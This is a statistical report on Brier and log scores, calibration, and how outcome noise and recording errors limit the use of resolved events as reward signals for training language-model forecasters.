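# Statistical noise in resolved outcomes as a reward signal for forecasting skill

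## Forecasts, resolutions and proper scores

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. Meteorologists, bettors and tournament forecasters have long made such forecasts, and developers now train large language models to make them. The event either happens or doesn't, so a forecast of 0.7 can only be checked against a yes or a no, and a good forecaster will sometimes look bad because something unlikely happened. Statisticians call the chance component of outcomes noise. It limits how quickly anyone can tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one, and it carries over into training whenever a developer rewards a model according to how events turned out.

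### One question from start to finish

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that gathers questions from a pool of 72 websites every day, puts them to a language model with web search, and trains the model on the results. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model would receive that question at 20:00 the evening before. It must search the web at least once before giving a single probability, which the system stores together with the searches. At 20:30 the next evening, a program written for that source looks up the published figure and records a 1 if the high fell in the band and a 0 if it did not. If the source has published nothing yet, or the program cannot match the figure to the question, the system marks the question unresolved and does not score it.

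The recorded answer is the *resolution* X, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecast is q. Suppose the model's forecast is q = 0.7, which is high for a two-degree band the night before but keeps the arithmetic simple.

The third quantity, which nobody ever observes, is the *hidden probability* p, the probability supported by the evidence available at forecast time. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring built around football prediction tournaments at the University of York, states that forecasters do not and cannot know the true probabilities. Some people doubt that true probabilities exist. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* mentions the view that a skilled enough team with enough resources could predict most events exactly, except for quantum experiments and chaotic systems. Defining p by the evidence avoids most of this dispute.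 On the evening of 17 April, the weather models leave several highs possible, and p is the probability an ideal reader of those models would give. By late afternoon the next day, p for the same question is close to 0 or 1. So p depends on the question, the time and the evidence available, and it does not require the atmosphere to be random.

### Two scores for a 70% forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast q and the resolution X, (q − X)². The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln q after a yes and −ln(1 − q) after a no. For both, lower is better and 0 is perfect. The forecast of 0.7 scores as follows (own arithmetic).

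| Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (X = 1) | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| No (X = 0) | 0.49 | 1.204 |

A forecast of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693 whatever the outcome, so these values are useful baselines for a forecaster with no information.

The two scores diverge for forecasts near 0 or 1. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens gets an infinite log score. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets all their money on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

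Published versions of the Brier score differ in sign and scale. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared error over both classes, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one above. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, keep the factor of two but add a minus sign, so that higher is better. MacKay halves the sum, which gives the same scale as the score above, but keeps the minus sign. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use (q − X)², with lower as better. They note that most recent work does the same and that such scores should really be called losses. This report uses their convention from here on. When a developer needs a reward, which must increase as forecasts improve, it is the negative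 of the Brier score, −0.09 or −0.49 in the example.

### What makes a score proper

Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, was concerned that forecasters who knew how they would be graded might forecast something other than what they expected. Working out how a forecast will affect the grade is often easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a score under which forecasters would do best by reporting what they believed. Such a score is now called *proper*, a term Gneiting and Raftery trace to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, though the idea goes back at least to Good in 1952. A score is proper if its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Below, "proper" without qualification means strictly proper.

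For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. The event happens with probability p, and then the score is (1 − q)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − p, and then the score is q². So

E[(q − X)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term, p(1 − p), is the variance of a yes/no event. It does not depend on the forecast, and no forecaster with this evidence can get an expected score below it. The second term is the penalty for saying q when the evidence supports p. It is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, which makes the score proper.

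If the evidence about Dallas supports 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the evidence supports only 0.6, the same forecast has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25, which a forecast of 0.5 would also get (own arithmetic). The 0.01 penalty for being ten percentage points off is small compared with the gap of 0.40 between the two scores the forecast can receive.

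Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts from a period in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who had said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, and someone who had said 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Halved, these are 0.21 and 0.22. With p set to the observed frequency of 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first and adds a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 for the second (own arithmetic). The actual forecaster scored 0.19, or 0.095 when halved. This is far below 0.21 because 0.21 is the minimum only for someone who cannot tell one day from another. The forecaster evidently could, and on a day of obvious rain p(1 − p) is close to zero.

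The log score splits in the same way. Its floor is the entropy of the event, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Saying 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.023 to a floor of 0.673. The Brier score penalises errors of the same size equally, so saying 1% instead of 2% adds 0.0001, as does saying 51% instead of 50%. The log score penalises errors more heavily near 0% and 100%, so the same two errors add 0.0039 and 0.0002, a ratio of about twenty (own arithmetic). Which score is right depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone insuring against rare disasters, for example, will care a good deal about the difference between 1% and 2%.

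The floor depends on the question, so average scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* gives the example of a rival forecasting site that copies a question about people landing on Mars before 2030 but changes the year to 2020. The outcome is more certain, so the rival gets better scores with no more skill. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 looks better, with an overall average of about 0.1.

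### Why counting right calls is not enough

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, is easier to explain than either score, and people often report it. Suppose p = 0.7. Forecasters who say 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all lean towards yes, so each is right 70% of the time. The honest forecast of 0.7 gets the best expected accuracy, but so do the other two, which is why Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. This report uses "proper" to mean strictly proper, so accuracy is not a proper score here. Paleka and colleagues would use accuracy on yes/no questions as a sanity check, never as the main metric. It is weakest on rare events, where forecasts of 1% and 40% get the same mark even though only one of them would be useful to an insurer.

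Some natural-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an employer pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.7 and says so expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but would expect 0.7 by saying 1.

A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the payment based on it is also proper. MacKay warns that a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the Brier score, because a bonus for crossing a threshold gives the forecaster a reason to misreport. Suppose the employer pays a bonus for any single score below 0.05. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it can never earn the bonus, since the best available score is 0.09. Reporting 0.8 instead yields 0.04 whenever the event happens, which earns the bonus 70% of the time (own arithmetic).

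### Outcome noise and wrong answers

A good forecast can score badly for two different reasons. One is *outcome noise*. For example, the evidence supported 0.7, but the high in Dallas was 87°F, so the event didn't happen and the forecaster scored 0.49, even though the forecast was good and the resolution was correct. The other is *resolution error*. The high was 84°F, so the event did happen, but the lookup program read the line for the wrong city and recorded the outcome as no.

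Paleka and colleagues give reasons to take the second kind seriously. They note that Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and they cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that an automated search system resolved.

Outcome noise does not change the best forecast, but resolution error does. Over many questions with p = 0.7, seven in ten resolve yes, and 0.7 has the best average score. If the record flips the true answer with probability η, it shows a yes with probability p + η(1 − 2p), and forecasting that number minimises the expected score. With η = 0.03, an event whose hidden probability is 0.99 is recorded as a yes only 96% of the time, so the best forecast is 0.96. At p = 0.7 the best forecast shifts only slightly, to 0.688 (own arithmetic). Adding questions averages out the noise but does not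 remove the shift, and a model that trains on such a record will learn the shifted number. Paleka and colleagues also show that, for questions whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster can improve the average log score under such errors by keeping forecasts within certain limits. For η = 0.03, their formula gives best limits of about 5.7% and 94.3%.

### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

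Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting its parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For forecasting, the developer samples several answers to the same question. Each answer, with its reasoning and final probability, is a *rollout*. To score the rollouts, the developer can either wait for the question to resolve, as Han and colleagues do, or use questions that have already resolved and keep later information away from the model. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open, gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date, and used the negative Brier score as the reward. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive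 Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the use of outcomes as rewards the most direct method in the field.

Resolved outcomes provide labels without paid annotators. As Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) put it in *Future-as-Label*, "Time creates free supervision". Questions are also plentiful. Han and colleagues' system turned up about 2,000 candidates a day, of which they kept 500. Developers also do not need worked examples of good forecasting for the model to imitate, which *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes as hard to come by. Scoring forecasts against outcomes, such as the temperature in Dallas, also keeps the model from earning reward through persuasive prose, as it can when a person or another model grades its reasoning.

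Outcome rewards also have clear drawbacks. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes them as sparse and delayed, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) adds that a lucky guess may turn out correct and a well-supported forecast wrong. Suppose four rollouts on one question give final probabilities of 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.6. The 0.8 rollout earns the highest reward if the answer is yes (−0.04), and the 0.55 rollout does if the answer is no (−0.3025). The 0.6 rollout is best only on average over the two outcomes, where its expected reward is −0.24, compared with −0.2425 for the 0.55 rollout and −0.28 for the 0.8 rollout (own arithmetic).

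## What one resolved question says about a probability

A 70% forecast is compatible with the question resolving either yes or no, as is any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%. One resolution therefore can't show that such a forecast was right or wrong. It can still count in favour of one forecast over another if the two gave different probabilities to what happened.

### How far one answer moves the odds

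Suppose one forecaster says 70%, another says 60%, and the question resolves yes. The *likelihood ratio*, which compares the probabilities they gave to that outcome, is 0.7 to 0.6, or 7 to 6, in favour of the first forecaster. If the question resolves no, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.3, or 4 to 3, in favour of the second. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right, and considered no others, would give the first a 54% chance of being right after a yes and 43% after a no (own arithmetic).

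That last step uses Bayes' theorem, under which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the underlying law that evidence supports whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio measures how strongly. Anyone who assigns probabilities to hypotheses can derive this law from Bayes' theorem. Likelihoodists, who refuse to assign such probabilities, adopt it as an axiom, while the classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects it. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who put forward a version of the law, later doubted that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts his objection but argues that suitably calibrating the ratio can meet it. The doubt matters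 less when two forecasters answer the same questions, because a ratio of 7 to 6 changes a bettor's odds on which of them is right by the same factor wherever it comes from.

The law compares one exact probability with another. The claim that 70% was wrong doesn't specify how likely a yes was, because it is equally consistent with 71% and 2%. A yes is evidence against 70% compared with any higher forecast, and evidence for it compared with any lower one. So a single resolution can't tell us whether 70% was a bad forecast until someone names the alternative.

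Over several independent questions the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Each yes adds 0.154 nats in favour of the 70% forecaster, and each no takes away 0.288. If 70% is right for every question, the average gain is

0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288 ≈ 0.022 nats a question.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, since the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two log scores. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires about 3.0 nats, which at this rate takes about 140 questions on average. After 140 questions, the evidence would still favour the 60% forecaster about one time in ten. Ten questions that resolve exactly as the 70% forecaster expects, with seven yeses and three noes, move even odds only to about 5 to 4 (own arithmetic).

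The same numbers appear in betting. MacKay describes Kelly betting, in which gamblers choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their money. A gambler who believes 70% and is offered fair odds for a 60% event should stake a quarter of their money on yes. If they start with £120, they will have £140 after a yes and £90 after a no, so one bet multiplies their money by 7/6 or 3/4, the two likelihood ratios (own arithmetic). A gambler who is right about the 70% will grow rich eventually, but the result of one bet is very little evidence of whether that will happen.

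### Forecasts of 0%, 1% and 50%

One resolved question can provide much more evidence when the forecasts are further apart or close to 0% or 100%. The table gives the odds for four pairs of forecasts, calculated for this report.

| Forecast | Rival | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 7 to 6 for the forecast | 4 to 3 for the rival |
| 0% | 20% | Forecast refuted | 5 to 4 for the forecast |
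| 1% | 20% | 20 to 1 for the rival | About 5 to 4 for the forecast |
| 50% | 70% | 7 to 5 for the rival | 5 to 3 for the forecast |

A single correctly recorded answer can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% and the answer is yes, or the forecast was 100% and the answer is no. Forecasters gain little by taking this risk. If the answer is no, a forecast of 0% gave that answer only 1.01 times the probability that a forecast of 1% did. MacKay mentions Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scots to think it possible that they were mistaken.

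A yes doesn't prove that a 1% forecast was wrong, but it favors a 20% forecast over it by 20 to 1. That is as much evidence as 140 questions give on average when comparing forecasts of 70% and 60%, and it takes 14 noes on questions with the same 1% and 20% forecasts to bring the odds back to even. The same yes favors the 1% forecast over a 0.5% forecast by 2 to 1. Someone who makes a hundred independent 1% forecasts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one yes, even if 1% is the correct probability each time.

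Evidence this strong requires accurate records, because a surprising resolution is partly evidence that the lookup program made a mistake. If 3% of recorded answers are wrong, a recorded yes favours a probability of 20% over 1% by only about 5.5 to 1, and over 0% by about 7 to 1 (own arithmetic).

A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 after either answer, so luck doesn't affect its score. But luck still decides which forecast scores better on a given question when a rival says 70%, because the rival does better after a yes and worse after a no. MacKay describes someone who always says 50% as a forecaster for whom luck does not exist, which is true only of that forecaster's own score.

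### Whether a single event has a true probability

We have assumed so far that one of the two forecasts was right, but some people would object that a single event has no correct probability. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) reviews the main accounts of what such a probability could mean and finds all of them unsatisfactory to some degree. One of his examples is an interview that President Obama gave in May 2011, three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Obama called the decision to send them a "55/45 situation", since nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there.

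Some philosophers think a probability is a physical chance, a tendency of the situation itself. This account does not suit Obama's number, because the physical facts had already settled whether bin Laden was there. Even for a coin toss, someone who knew enough about the thumb, the air and the table might be able to predict the result, and the chance would then be 0 or 1. Dawid adds that the account offers little guidance on how to find a chance except by looking at frequencies.

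Others identify the probability with a long-run frequency. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that to find the probability of a single event, we must first place it in a suitable *reference class*, a set of similar cases with known results. But every event belongs to many such classes. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics examination. The risk that he fails might be the share of his other examinations that he has failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. These numbers usually differ, and neither uses all the available data. A narrower class would describe Karl better but contain fewer people, and the narrowest would contain only Karl.

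The third account treats a probability as a judgement based on given evidence. Some of its supporters consider this judgement personal, so a forecaster's 40% for rain describes the odds at which that forecaster would bet, and two forecasters with the same data may differ. Others hold that the evidence itself determines the probability. The hidden probability p is of this second kind. This view makes sense of Obama's 55% even though the facts about bin Laden were already settled, but as Dawid notes, nobody has a routine way to compute the probability that a body of evidence supports.

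The reference class problem remains when we move from frequencies to evidence. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that basically every account of probability faces some version of the problem, and that the practical question of which class to use will always remain. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues instead that this is not really a problem. It also reports Hájek's conclusion that probabilities are always conditional on some way of describing the event. That conclusion requires little change to p, which already depends on the evidence and the time of the forecast. Once forecasters have stated both, any disagreement about the number at least has a definite subject.

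This dependence means that two forecasters can give different numbers and both be right given their own evidence. Suppose the evening's weather models support 70% on a large set of days, and an extra instrument reading would split those days equally between 90% and 50%. The forecaster without the reading is right to say 70% on all of them and expects a Brier score of 0.21, while the one with the reading expects 0.17 (own arithmetic). A forecaster who could foresee everything would say only 0% or 100%. Dawid makes the general point that probabilities based on more information vary around those based on less, and average out to them.

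### Comparing forecasters without knowing p

We can compare two forecasters without settling this dispute. The 70% forecast has a better Brier score than the 60% forecast by 0.07 after a yes, and a worse one by 0.13 after a no. These differences depend only on the forecasts and the answer, not on p. The average gain of 0.022 nats did depend on p, because it assumed that 70% was right. MacKay likewise compares real forecasters directly with each other.

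Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, explains why such comparisons measure skill in the long run. The floor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it cancels, and only the difference between the forecasters' penalties remains. His algebra uses true probabilities, though in a footnote he leaves their meaning to philosophy. Dawid does without true probabilities. He wants people to judge his forecasts against outcomes and never against the "objective" risks of individual events, because nobody can know those risks and, in his view, "there are no such things!"

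Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) give a stronger reply in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. They grant that outcomes cannot reveal individual probabilities. If it rains on half of all days with no pattern, nobody can tell whether each day had a 50% probability of rain or whether the rainy days were fixed in advance, so that each day's probability was 0 or 1. But someone who believes the probability is 50% every day must accept that this is wrong if another forecaster has a lower squared error on days neither of them has seen before.

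Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure for two people whose models disagree on many cases. The two people find a large group of cases on which the models also disagree about the average outcome, such as all the days on which one model gives a much higher probability of rain than the other. If the first model predicts rain on 70% of those days, the second predicts 60%, and it rains on 61%, the first model is wrong about the group. Its owner corrects its predictions for that group, which lowers its squared error, and they repeat the procedure. Each round improves at least one model, so the process must eventually stop, at which point the models nearly agree on nearly all cases.

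The procedure guarantees agreement, but two models can agree long before either reaches the truth. It also guarantees nothing about any one case. Roth and colleagues imagine a person, Kasey, who may be among the 1% of people on whom the models still differ, and they admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. The reply therefore works for ranking and improving forecasters, which is most of what a tournament or a training run needs, but it does not recover p for a single question. If two forecasters both say 60% when their evidence supports 90%, their scores are identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. To find it, someone has to add a better forecaster or check the 60% forecasts against how often the events happened.

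### Calibration belongs to sets of forecasts

A set of forecasts is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. This definition works only for a set, because the frequency of yes on a single question is either 0 or 1. Every forecast in between would then count as miscalibrated, including the best one available.

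Dawid discusses an argument by Hart, Michie and Cooke, who study violence risk. They considered a card game that the player wins 75% of the time, and calculated a margin of error for the share of wins of 74–76% over 10,000 deals and 66–82% over 100 deals. They then applied the same method to one deal and got 12–99%. Dawid objects that the share of wins in one deal can only be 0% or 100%, so an interval like this doesn't usefully describe it. The probability of winning is known to be 75%, so the interval doesn't describe uncertainty about that either.

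Calibration, even over a large set of forecasts, can miss most of what makes a forecaster useful. In Brier's ten rain forecasts, saying 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would have more than doubled the actual forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) use weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Someone who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the forecaster who always says 50%.

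Foster and Hart explain this by splitting the average Brier score into two parts. The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that number. The *refinement score* is the variance of the outcomes among questions with the same forecast. It is low when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones, which takes knowledge of the subject. A low calibration score doesn't require that knowledge, since Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by their Brier score. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than poor refinement. Replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier questions with the same forecast removes the calibration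 part of the score in the long run.

Checking calibration alone can favour the less informed forecaster. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one is elected. Another gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to the rest. This forecaster gave the winner ten times the probability but looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. The second forecaster still gets the better average Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (own arithmetic).

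A stricter test can catch a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Dawid would check calibration on subsets of the questions, such as every second day, or Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but fails on the odd days. Dawid then considers forecasters who use the same information and are calibrated on every subset that can be chosen using it. Over an endless sequence of questions, their forecasts must get ever closer to each other. This is about as close as outcomes come to determining individual probabilities, but it still doesn't determine any particular one, because a forecaster could change the numbers for the first thousand days and still pass every test.

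## The variance of the Brier and log scores

A correct 70% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but its score on any one question is either 0.09 or 0.49. To interpret a set of results, we need to know how much these scores vary around their average and how large that variation is compared with the penalty for a bad forecast.

### How much one score varies

On a yes/no question, a score has only two possible values. It equals the score after a no, plus X times the gap between the two. The variance of X is p(1 − p), so the variance of the score is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, derive this for scoring rules in general. For the Brier score, the gap is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q. For the log score, it is ln(1 − q) − ln q, which is the log-odds of q with the sign reversed. So

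Var[Brier] = (1 − 2q)² p(1 − p)

Var[log] = [ln(q/(1 − q))]² p(1 − p).

The table gives the mean and standard deviation (SD, the square root of the variance) of each score for forecasters who report the true probability (q = p). The figures are our own calculations.

| Forecast | Brier mean | Brier SD | Log mean | Log SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.183 | 0.611 | 0.388 |
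| 90% | 0.09 | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.659 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.457 |

More confident forecasts have better mean scores, but their scores vary more relative to the mean. At 70% the Brier SD is a little smaller than the mean, while at 99% it is almost ten times the mean. The SD also describes the scores at 99% poorly, because the forecaster scores 0.0001 on almost every question and 0.98 on about one in a hundred.

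Multiplying a proper score by a constant changes its SD but not its rankings, so noise has to be measured relative to the size of the penalty. The log score's larger SDs therefore don't make it noisier than the Brier score.

### Entropy, exposure and penalty

MacKay splits a score into three parts. With lower scores better, his identity for the Brier score is

(q − X)² = p(1 − p) + (X − p)(1 − 2q) + (q − p)².

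He calls the first part, the floor from the earlier proof, the *entropy*. The second part, the *exposure*, is the only one that contains the outcome, so all of the variance comes from it. Its average is zero because X is p on average. The third part is the penalty. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) has the same first and third parts for the Brier score, under the names entropy and divergence.

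If a forecaster says 70% when the evidence supports 60%, the Brier score will be 0.16 below its expected value after a yes and 0.24 above it after a no. Both deviations are far larger than the 0.01 that the forecaster's error adds to the expected score (own arithmetic).

The log score splits the same way:

log score = entropy of p + (X − p) ln((1 − q)/q) + Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Over many independent questions, the average exposure shrinks towards zero. The average entropy approaches a value determined by the questions, and the average penalty approaches a value determined by the forecaster's errors.

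### Why luck outweighs skill on one question

Now compare a forecaster who says q = p + d with a perfect one who says p. Both answer the same question, so the entropy cancels, and the difference between their Brier scores is

(q − X)² − (p − X)² = d² − 2d(X − p).

The difference in Brier score between a forecast of p + d and a forecast of the true probability p has mean d² and SD 2|d|√(p(1 − p)). As the error d shrinks, the mean falls faster than the SD. With p = 0.5 and an error of ten percentage points, the worse forecaster's score is worse by 0.01 on average, with an SD of 0.1. If the error is only five points, the average difference falls to 0.0025, but the SD only halves, to 0.05. Small errors are therefore harder to detect than large ones, and as a forecaster improves, the remaining errors become harder to detect.

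MacKay explains the square by noting that a proper score has its best expected value at the true probability, and a smooth curve is flat at its best point. Another explanation comes from the decisions people make with forecasts. Suppose each user takes a precaution whenever the forecast probability exceeds some threshold, which depends on what the precaution costs. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes Schervish's 1989 result that proper scores add up the avoidable losses over all such thresholds. If the true probability is 60%, a forecast of 70% misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between those numbers. A user with a threshold of 61% loses almost nothing by acting wrongly, since the choice was nearly balanced. Halving the error halves both the range of users misled and their average loss, so the total loss falls to a quarter.

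Dividing the mean by the SD gives the signal-to-noise ratio on one question:

|d| / (2√(p(1 − p))).

At p = 0.5 the ratio is |d|, so an error of ten points gives 0.1. At p = 0.9 the same error gives 0.17. An error of a given number of points is easier to detect near 0% and 100%, but it is also a much bigger mistake there. If errors are measured in odds instead, they are harder to detect near the extremes. A forecaster whose odds are 10% too high says 52.4% instead of 50%, for a ratio of 0.024, or 99.09% instead of 99%, for a ratio of 0.0045 (own arithmetic).

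### The ratio is the same for any smooth proper score

For small errors, no other score has a better ratio on a single question. Let H(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who says p when the true probability is p, which is p(1 − p) for the Brier score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains that each sufficiently regular proper score on yes/no events is determined by its own weight function w, essentially as a consequence of Taylor's theorem. The weight is w(p) = −H″(p), which is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score.

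If a forecaster says p + d instead of p, the expected score changes by about ½w(p)d², the second-order term of the Taylor series. The gap between the scores after a yes and after a no is H′(q), and moving the forecast by d changes that gap by about w(p)|d|. Multiplying this by the SD of X gives the SD of the score difference. So

mean ≈ ½ w(p) d²

SD ≈ w(p) |d| √(p(1 − p)).

The weight w appears once in each line and cancels when we divide. The derivation requires w to be positive and continuous at p. Accuracy fails this condition because all its weight is at the 50% threshold.

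The next table compares the exact ratios for errors of various sizes (own arithmetic).

| Evidence supports | Forecast | Ratio, Brier score | Ratio, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.045 | 0.061 |

The Brier and log scores differ when the error is large compared with the distance to 0% or 100%. Overconfidence is then slightly easier to detect with the log score than with the Brier score, and underconfidence is slightly harder to detect.

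*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) tested the two scores on very rare events. It compared two forecasts for 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. A forecast was preferred only if the whole confidence interval for the expected score difference lay on its side of zero. When the higher forecast was true, it was preferred 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the log score. When the lower one was true, it was preferred 15% of the time under both. The wrong forecast was almost never preferred, so most comparisons were inconclusive even though the forecasts differed by a factor of three.

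The gap between 21% and 30% comes from a single earthquake. Each forecast gives every cell the same probability, so the difference in either score depends only on how many cells had an earthquake. The higher forecast needed twelve such cells to get the better log score and thirteen to get the better Brier score. Its expected Brier score is better when the true rate is above 6.7 cells in 10,000, the midpoint of the two forecasts, and its expected log score is better when the true rate is above 6.1 (own arithmetic).

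### Where the two scores still differ

Real question sets mix likely and unlikely events, so the weights no longer cancel. Suppose a forecaster says 60% on a question where the evidence supports 50%, and 4% on another where it supports 2%. The first mistake counts 25 times as much as the second under the Brier score, and about three times as much under the log score. If the outcomes are independent, the signal-to-noise ratio against a perfect forecaster over both questions is 0.104 for the Brier score and 0.118 for the log score (own arithmetic).

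When a perfect forecaster competes with one who makes small errors on any mixed set of independent questions, no smooth proper score has a higher ratio of mean to SD than the log score. This follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the mean and SD above. The log score weights each question by 1/(p(1 − p)), which is the inverse of the outcome's variance. Statisticians use the same inverse-variance weighting to get the best result when they combine measurements of unequal precision.

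Simulations of football matches support the same conclusion. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) reports two experiments, one using probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds on real matches. The log score identified a set of perfect forecasts sooner than the Brier score. A football match has three possible outcomes, so these experiments go a little beyond the yes/no case.

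Real forecasters are imperfect, though, and Wheatcroft notes that proper scores often disagree about two imperfect forecasts, however many questions they cover. If the evidence supports 90%, a forecast of 95% has a better expected Brier score than one of 84%, because it is closer, but a worse expected log score (own arithmetic). *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that when two forecasts are equally far off, the log score favours the more cautious one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports a case in real data where the two scores rank a pair of forecasts in opposite orders. Such disagreements arise because the scores weight users' thresholds differently. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score's weight grows without limit towards 0 and 1.

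The unlimited weight also means an unlimited loss. A forecaster who says 99.99% and is wrong gets a log score of 9.21. Over 100 questions, that answer adds 0.092 to the average log score, but it can add at most 0.01 to the average Brier score (own arithmetic). A few surprises can therefore decide who wins under the log score. Serafini and colleagues think this may be right for an earthquake alarm, where overconfidence puts lives at risk, and suggest the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. They illustrate the Brier score's tolerance with an event that has a true probability of 0.1%. A forecast of exactly 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%, even though 0% means the event is impossible. For a tournament of ordinary political questions, the choice of score probably matters little, and the log score's advantage on rare disasters depends on accurate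 records.

### The standard error of an average score

Averaging scores over N independent questions divides the variance by N, so the SD of the average, called its *standard error*, is the SD of a single score divided by √N. For a hundred questions with correct 70% forecasts, the standard error is 0.018 for the Brier score and 0.039 for the log score. Correlated outcomes usually make it larger.

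According to the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Brier Score*, a forecaster whose long-run average is 0.21 can score 0.16 in a 30-question competition by luck alone. If the forecaster correctly gives every question a 70% chance of resolving yes, they should expect nine noes, and scoring 0.16 or better requires five or fewer. This happens about 8% of the time (own arithmetic).

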